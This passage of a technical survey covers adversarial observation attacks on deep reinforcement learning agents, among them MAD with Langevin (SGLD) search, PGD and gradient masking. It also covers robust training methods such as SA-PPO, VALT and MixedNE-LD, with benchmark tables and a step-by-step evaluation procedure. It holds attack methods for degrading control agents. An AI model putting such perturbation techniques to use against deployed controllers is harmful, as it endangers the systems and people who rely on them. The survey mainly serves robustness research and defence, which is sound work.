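Oikarinen and colleagues also saw returns rise slightly under PGD in some tests, which they attribute to the attack trying to change the action without regard to reward. The toy environment shows that such an attack can raise returns, but the increases in these tests were mostly about the size of the statistical error, such as from 33.2 to 33.4 on Freeway, so they could also be due to chance.

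### When gradients mislead the search

A gradient search can fail because the network's gradients point nowhere useful, even though harmful perturbations exist. This is called *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent defences for image classifiers relied on it, and they showed how to get around such defences. They distinguish three causes, all of which could occur in trained agents:

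- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect. Rounding observations to whole brightness steps, for instance, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.
- *Stochastic gradients* depend on randomness during the test, such as an agent's randomly drawn actions. MAD avoids this by comparing whole distributions.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* are too small or too large to use. A DDPG agent whose torque is pinned near its limit by a tanh output has gradients close to zero.

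Sign steps partly protect MAD against small gradients because they ignore the gradient's length, but the Langevin noise undoes some of that protection. If $\beta$ is read as a temperature, the noise for Hopper makes a coordinate with a gradient of 0.001 move in the wrong direction 49% of the time. Without the noise, the coordinate would always move in the right direction if the gradient's sign were correct.

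*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists results to expect when gradients are useful. Attacks with many steps should beat one-step attacks, and gradient attacks should beat gradient-free ones. Attacks that use the model's own weights should beat attacks transferred from a similar model. With an unlimited budget, an attack should always succeed. If any of these does not hold, the gradients may not be useful.

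Several published results on agents seem to show a supposedly stronger attack doing no more damage than a weaker one. MAD failed to beat random noise on Walker2d in 2020 and failed to beat Snooping on two robots in 2021. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* reports that a simulated four-legged robot on hilly ground scored 0.811 under one-step FGSM and 0.827 under PGD, although the difference is well within the variation between the ten episodes.

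None of this proves that the agents' gradients are masked. An attack on an image classifier aims to change the label, so a weak result suggests a problem with the search. But a large change in an agent's action doesn't necessarily lower its return, and that mismatch alone could produce the same pattern. A fair check would apply the list to the KL divergence instead of the return.

Reinforcement learning itself may affect gradients. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers with the same architecture, trained either by reinforcement learning or in the usual way. During a PGD attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1 for the classifier trained by reinforcement learning and 0.6 for the other. The gradient's direction was also less stable under small changes to the image for the classifier trained by reinforcement learning. Sign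 steps would compensate for the shorter gradients but not for the unstable directions. It is not known whether agents that control robots have the same problem.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments, a HalfCheetah agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method scored 4,175 without an attack and 4,173 under MAD at a budget of 0.15. This could mean that the agent is robust or that the search failed to find a damaging perturbation. At the same budget, Andam and colleagues' strongest attacker removed 23% of the return of another agent trained with this method. This suggests that the method does make agents more robust on HalfCheetah, but less so than the MAD result implies.

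### Testing whether the noise helps

A researcher would need to compare SGLD with PGD from a random start to find out whether Langevin noise improves the MAD search. Both searches should run on the same recorded observations with the same number of steps, restarts and gradient evaluations, use sign steps, and return the best point they visit. The researcher should tune the step size separately for each and try several noise levels for SGLD. A third version, with noise only in the first step, would show whether any benefit comes from the later noise or just from where the search starts.

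The two searches should be scored by KL divergence, since both maximise it. Comparing returns would mix the optimiser's failure to reach the maximum divergence with the mismatch between high divergence and low return. It would also let each search lead the agent into different states.

A limited search of the literature, including papers from 2025 and 2026, found no comparison that isolates how SGLD's noise affects how close the attack comes to the worst case. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* uses SGLD for its MAD attack without testing an alternative. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs MAD with projected gradient ascent instead, so not all researchers treat the noise as essential to the attack. The experiments on the four-legged robot include PGD and FGSM with a random start, but not SGLD, and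 they measure return. The closest evidence is Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou's comparison of SGLD with power iteration, but these are entirely different search methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

Running all three versions on 1,000 Hopper observations, with 100 gradients each, would take about 3 billion multiplications, which a single processor core can do in seconds. Until someone runs this experiment on a range of agents, the claim that later noise makes MAD stronger has no direct support.

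### An evaluation procedure

A developer who wants to know how far to trust a MAD result can proceed as follows:

1. Record about 1,000 observations, some from normal episodes and some from attacked ones.
2. Run the MAD search on each observation and note the KL divergence. Compare it with the best of an equal number of random perturbations, and with a search that has noise only in the first step.
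3. Double the number of steps, then the number of restarts, until the divergence stops rising.
4. Compute an upper bound with CROWN. If it is close to the divergence found, the search is good enough. If it is far above, the optimiser's gap remains unknown.
5. Look for signs of gradient masking, using the KL divergence as the score. Also raise the budget well beyond the intended one, and check that the agent eventually fails.
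6. Attack complete episodes with MAD, RS and learned adversaries, and take the lowest average return as the estimate of the worst case.
7. Score the perturbations from RS and the learned adversaries by KL divergence, and run MAD in the same states. If theirs is higher, improve the MAD search. If theirs is lower but they remove more reward, the problem lies in MAD's objective, and more gradient steps will not fix it.
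8. For an agent with discrete actions, add the action certification rate and GWC.

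## Langevin sampling in the training of robust agents

A developer can run the MAD search during training and penalise the agent for every change in action the search finds. Zhang and colleagues did this with PPO and DDPG and named the resulting methods SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, after the SA-MDP.

### One training iteration

SA-PPO alternates between running the agent and updating it:

1. The agent runs for 2,048 steps in the simulator. It receives its true observations throughout, because SA-PPO does not attack the agent while it gathers experience.
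2. PPO updates its value network and estimates the *advantage* of each action taken, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent's average in that state.
3. For every visited state $s$, ten SGLD steps look for the observation $\hat{s}$ within the current budget that changes the action distribution most.
4. PPO adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

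Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's usual objective, which grows as actions with a high advantage become more likely, and $N$ is the number of states. (The printed algorithm leaves out the minus sign, which would train the agent to earn less.)

Step 3 changes the observation with the weights fixed, and step 4 updates the weights with the perturbed observation $\hat{s}$ fixed. If the search has found the true maximum, treating $\hat{s}$ as a constant in step 4 gives the correct gradient, because the gradient of the maximum value with respect to the weights equals the gradient at the maximizing point with that point held fixed. PPO passes over the batch ten times in groups of 64 states, for a total of 320 updates. The printed algorithm keeps the same perturbations throughout these updates, so they become slightly outdated as the policy changes.

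A policy that ignored its observation would incur no penalty, but it could not walk. The weight $\kappa$ balances the penalty against task performance, and Zhang and colleagues chose it from six values between 0.003 and 1.

The budget starts at zero, rises linearly over the first three quarters of training and then stays at its final value. Hopper trains for 976 iterations, so the budget is 0.05 halfway through and reaches 0.075 at iteration 732. Presumably this gives the robot time to learn to walk before it has to be robust.

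SA-DDPG applies the same idea to batches of stored experience. It uses five SGLD steps and penalises the distance between the actor's actions on the original and perturbed observations, while the critic's training is unchanged. The penalty is absent for the first million training steps. The perturbation budget then grows for half a million steps and stays constant for the last half million.

Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking agents during training. They trained PPO agents under the critic attack, on either half of all steps or every step. On Hopper, these agents scored only 174 and 6 points respectively when tested without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO, so they had barely learned to move. DDPG agents did learn under attack, but they did not reliably learn to resist it. The Hopper agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 41 points under the strongest attack,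 compared with 606 for the ordinary agent.

### SGLD against convex relaxation

SGLD can miss the largest change in action, which makes the penalty too small. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a penalty equal to an upper bound on that change, computed by convex relaxation. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest of their five attacks.

| Agent | No attack: ordinary | SGLD | Relaxation | Strongest attack: ordinary | SGLD | Relaxation |
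|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 3,523 | 3,704 | 734 | 1,403 | 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,912 | 4,487 | 914 | 2,468 | 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 6,624 | 6,401 | 884 | 6,074 | 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 2,186 | 2,254 | 142 | 2,007 | 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 3,068 | 3,128 | 606 | 1,609 | 1,202 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 423 | 1,000 |
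| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −5.4 | −5.2 | −27.9 | −12.1 | −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 3,318 | 4,540 | 790 | 1,210 | 1,986 |

Both SGLD and relaxation training made the agent more robust in every row. For PPO, the SGLD agents did better under attack on all three robots. For DDPG, SGLD did better on Ant and Hopper, relaxation did better on Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, and the difference on Reacher is too small to mean anything.

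The PPO comparison is weaker than it looks, because each figure comes from a single agent. Zhang and colleagues did train at least 15 agents per setting, and their plots show that the penalty helps consistently. That supports robust training as a whole, but the gap between the two solvers on Hopper could easily be due to chance variation between trained agents. The DDPG figures are more trustworthy because they are for the median of 11 agents.

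SGLD was also faster for PPO, though not for DDPG. Training took this many hours:

| Agent | Ordinary | SGLD | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.57 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.61 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 4.6 | 11.0 | 20.3 |
| DDPG, Reacher | 5.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| DDPG, Ant | 6.1 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The DDPG overhead is modest partly because the penalty is off for the first half of training. On Ant, SGLD added 34% to the total training time, so the second half probably took around 70% longer.

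Relaxation did clearly better than PGD on Atari games. Zhang and colleagues used each method to train DQN agents with a penalty that applies when a perturbation could bring another action's value to within a small margin of the preferred action's. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained agent scored 20,402 on RoadRunner and the relaxation-trained agent scored 44,732. The gaps were smaller on BankHeist (1,006 against 1,232) and Freeway (23.7 against 30.0), and there was no gap on Pong.

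### How an imperfect search can train a robust agent

Stopping the search at a poor local maximum is less harmful during training than when attacking a trained agent. An attacker who does so underestimates the worst-case damage, and no later step corrects the error. During training, changing the weights to fix one perturbation also changes the agent's response to others.

In the two-peak example, the policy is $a(x) = w_1 x + w_2 x^2$, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4$. The torque is 0.14 at the better peak, $x = 0.1$, and −0.06 at the worse one, $x = -0.1$. If the search ends at the worse peak, the penalty is $a(-0.1)^2$, and its gradient with respect to the two weights is $(0.012, -0.0012)$. A small training step therefore lowers $w_1$ and slightly raises $w_2$. This still reduces the torque at the better peak, by 42% as much as if the search had found that peak. The next iteration starts a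 new search, which may end at the better peak.

A large network has many more weights, and its responses at two distant observations may be less related. But training also visits thousands of similar states and searches around each one. The small budgets at the start also help, because the score has fewer peaks in a small box.

If the search stayed at the true observation, the penalty and its gradient would both be zero, and SA-PPO would be ordinary PPO. The gains in the table show that the search moved, but not that Langevin noise was responsible. Shen and colleagues trained smooth policies with a noiseless search from a random start.

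Relaxation has the opposite weakness, because it also penalizes the policy for changes that no perturbation can cause. Zhang and colleagues trained with a tighter method than plain interval bounds, but some slack remains. This slack could force a policy to limit its reactions to observations more than robustness requires. Without an attack, the relaxation-trained PPO agents earned lower returns than the SGLD-trained ones on Walker2d and Humanoid, which fits this explanation, but higher returns on Hopper, which does not.

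A bound that is several times too high acts like a larger $\kappa$, so using the same six values of $\kappa$ for both solvers does not compare them at equal strength. Both solvers also target the change in action rather than the lost reward, so even a perfect solution to the inner problem may not give the highest return under attack.

### Testing with the training objective

The MAD attack reduced the SGLD-trained PPO agent's return on Hopper from 3,523 to 2,997, a loss of 15%, while the RS attack reduced it to 1,403, a loss of 60%. MAD is a poor test of this agent because it maximises the same divergence that training penalised, with the same optimiser and budget.

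Training can lower the penalty in two ways. The policy may come to act almost identically on all nearby observations, or its score may become harder for a ten-step search to maximize. A MAD test with the settings used in training can't distinguish between them.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, report a more extreme case. They trained a Walker2d agent with the SA-PPO penalty and a network that has a memory, then attacked it in several ways:

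| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 4,323 |
| MAD | 4,305 |
| RS | 4,097 |
| SA-RL adversary trained with PPO | 4,101 |
| SA-RL adversary trained with SAC | 293 |
| PA-AD adversary trained with SAC | 281 |

SAC (soft actor-critic) learns action values from stored experience and rewards an agent for varying its actions. Only the adversaries trained with SAC exposed the agent's weakness. Their standard deviations, around 900 over 20 episodes, are consistent with the robot falling almost at once in 19 episodes and walking normally in the other. A developer who had run only MAD, RS and an SA-RL adversary trained with PPO would have judged this agent almost perfectly robust.

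### Adding reward to the penalty

The SA-PPO penalty treats a harmless change in action like a ruinous one of the same size. Andam and colleagues derived a bound on lost return that separates the two. Let $J(\pi)$ be the agent's discounted return, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ its behaviour under the strongest adversary and $A^\pi(s,a)$ the advantage of an action. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] + \alpha_A\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\right]$$

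where both averages are over the states that the undisturbed agent visits, and $\alpha_A$ is a constant that depends on $\gamma$ and the largest advantage. The first term is large when the adversary brings about actions that are worse than average. It is essentially what RADIAL penalises. The second is the change in action that SA-PPO penalises. The bound gives a reason for combining the two penalties, which researchers had already found to work better than either alone.

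Andam and colleagues also replace the fixed weight on the penalty with one that the algorithm learns. They ask for the highest ordinary return subject to a minimum return $d$ under attack:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \ge d$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while the agent violates the constraint and falls once it satisfies it. SA-PPO's $\kappa$ is such a multiplier, held constant. Adjusting $\lambda$ during training replaces a search over values of $\kappa$. However, the return under the strongest adversary is not available during training, so the algorithm estimates it from bounds like the one above, and the estimate is as loose as those bounds.

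### Why train against a distribution of perturbations

A single deterministic adversary can do maximum damage to a fixed agent, but an agent in training adapts to whatever adversary it faces.

Suppose a controller should output a torque equal to its position $x$, and an adversary always reports $x + 0.1$. If the agent trains on these reports, it learns to subtract 0.1. The adversary can then switch to reporting $x - 0.1$, and the agent is off by 0.2, twice the error of an agent that had never adapted. More training reverses the correction, the adversary can switch again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

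Now let the adversary choose either report with equal probability. An agent that subtracts a correction $c$ has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.1 - c)^2 = 0.01 + c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = 0$. The agent learns not to correct at all, and no report within the budget can then cause an error above 0.1.

SA-PPO avoids the chase differently, by training the agent only to act similarly on nearby observations, not to act well on a particular false one. This can't teach an agent to plan for poor observations. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, and the wide one is better in fog. An agent learns to choose the wide bridge only if training takes account of how much bad observations would reduce its reward later.

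### Langevin dynamics on the players' weights

Kamalaruban and colleagues use Langevin dynamics to search over network weights rather than observation perturbations. Their method, MixedNE-LD, adds the noise to the weights of both an agent's network and an adversary's. The adversary chooses its own action instead of altering the observations, and the environment executes a blend of 90% of the agent's action and 10% of the adversary's.

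With $\theta$ for the agent's weights, $\omega$ for the adversary's and $J(\theta,\omega)$ for the agent's return, the aim is a pair of distributions, $p$ over agents and $q$ over adversaries, that solves

$$\max_p \min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\left[J(\theta,\omega)\right]$$

The solution is called a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own distribution. In each round, the agent takes several noisy gradient steps that raise the return, and the adversary takes several that lower it. The algorithm keeps a running average of each player's weights and starts the next round near those averages. At the end it returns one agent and one adversary, so the distributions are used only during training.

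Kamalaruban and colleagues explain the purpose of the noise with a small game in which each player has a single weight between −2 and 2:

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

The agent maximizes $f$ and the adversary minimizes it. The equilibrium is at $(0,0)$, where $f = 0$, but both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$. At those points $f = -0.25$, the lowest value the agent could get by changing $\theta$ alone. The agent gets stuck there because its gradient is zero, much as a MAD search without noise gets stuck at the true observation.

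If both players follow the gradient in very small steps, $\theta^2 + \omega^2$ never changes, so they move along a circle around the equilibrium. Starting from $(1,1)$, they stop at about $(1.37, 0.37)$, where $\theta\omega = 0.5$. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient methods get stuck in this way from any start with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5, and that their own method moves away from these stopping points on average.

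The theorem measures progress by the average decrease in $\theta\omega$ over two rounds. From that stopping point, the decrease is less than 0.00001 at a step size of 0.01, so the theorem does not guarantee a quick escape. In the simulations, the method stays near that point for a few iterations and then leaves.

They report that MixedNE-LD beat existing methods on several MuJoCo tasks when test conditions differed from those in training. Langevin training of an agent with the ordinary objective and no adversary did about as well as gradient training with an adversary, or better. They say the examples are meant to show that sampling makes training more stable, not that a mixed equilibrium is a better goal. They also expect the noise to be slightly harmful in problems without such traps.

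The agents in these experiments always received true observations, so the results do not show whether Langevin noise on the weights protects against observation attacks. Later work on such attacks still uses many adversaries. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues that trains an ensemble of adversaries, typically about ten.

### A soft adversary for observations

For observation perturbations, the 2021 paper on learned adversaries introduced ATLA, which trains the agent and an SA-RL adversary in turn, each against the current version of the other. The agent learns to plan for attacks, but each network needs its own experience. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, ATLA took 10 million simulator steps on HalfCheetah and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as SA-PPO.

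Their alternative, VALT, needs no separate experience for the adversary. It replaces the single worst perturbation with a distribution $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$ that must stay close to a *prior* $p$, here the uniform distribution over the box. Let $V(s,\hat{s})$ be the expected action value when the agent is in $s$ but observes $\hat{s}$. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the adversary minimises

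$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s} \sim \nu}\left[V(s,\hat{s})\right] + \alpha\, D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

The first term favours harmful perturbations and the second charges the adversary for concentrating on a few of them. The exact solution is

$$\nu^*(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto p(\hat{s} \mid s)\, e^{-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha}$$

With a uniform prior, this is the Gibbs distribution for the score $-V$ at temperature $\alpha$, so the soft adversary approaches the ordinary worst-case adversary as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

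The extra experience is unnecessary because one player's gain is the other's loss. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the adversary's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed, so the agent's critic can be used for both players. The critic learns from targets computed on the assumption that the soft adversary will also disturb the next observation, so unlike the RS critic, it estimates returns under a continuing attack.

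VALT could draw its perturbations with Langevin steps, but Nakanishi and colleagues use two other methods:

- VALT-SOFT trains a second network to imitate $\nu^*$. Each draw then takes one pass through that network. The network needs only stored states and the agent's critic to learn from, and resetting it every few steps made the results slightly more stable.
- VALT-EPS uses a simpler mixture. With a fixed probability it takes the result of a PGD search for the lowest action value, and otherwise a uniformly random point in the box. Two gradient steps from a random start were enough.

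On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when every observation during data collection was adversarial, because the agent became too pessimistic. An even mix of true and perturbed observations generally worked well.

The table shows the lowest average return over 20 episodes under any of the attacks, for the agent from the median training run. "SAC + penalty" adds the SA-PPO penalty to SAC, and "SAC, alternating" alternates between training a SAC agent and training a PPO adversary. The last column shows the best of four robust methods based on PPO.

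| Robot | SAC | SAC + penalty | SAC, alternating | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | Best PPO method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 | 3,504 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 | 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 | 3,791 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 | 3,196 |

VALT has a clear lead only on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, even ordinary SAC was hard to damage. On Walker2d, the simple penalty and VALT-SOFT are too close to separate with 20 episodes. The best result on Ant came from PPO with the SA-PPO penalty, although that agent trained for 10 million steps and the VALT agents for 3 million. Except on Walker2d, the VALT agents also had the SA-PPO penalty, so the soft adversary usually supplemented the search for the largest change in action.

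VALT beat alternating training on three of the four robots, using at most about a quarter of the simulator steps. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that alternating training has to find a sharp balance point between an agent and an adversary that both keep changing, and that the soft adversary makes this point easier to reach.

On HalfCheetah without an attack, VALT-EPS earned 6,027 points, compared with 10,985 for ordinary SAC. Its lowest score under attack was 4,647, from a PGD attack on its own critic, while the strongest learned adversary reduced its score to 5,216. The critic was trained under a simulated attack, so its values reflect which actions are harmful when the attack continues, and an attacker with access to the critic can use those values against the agent.
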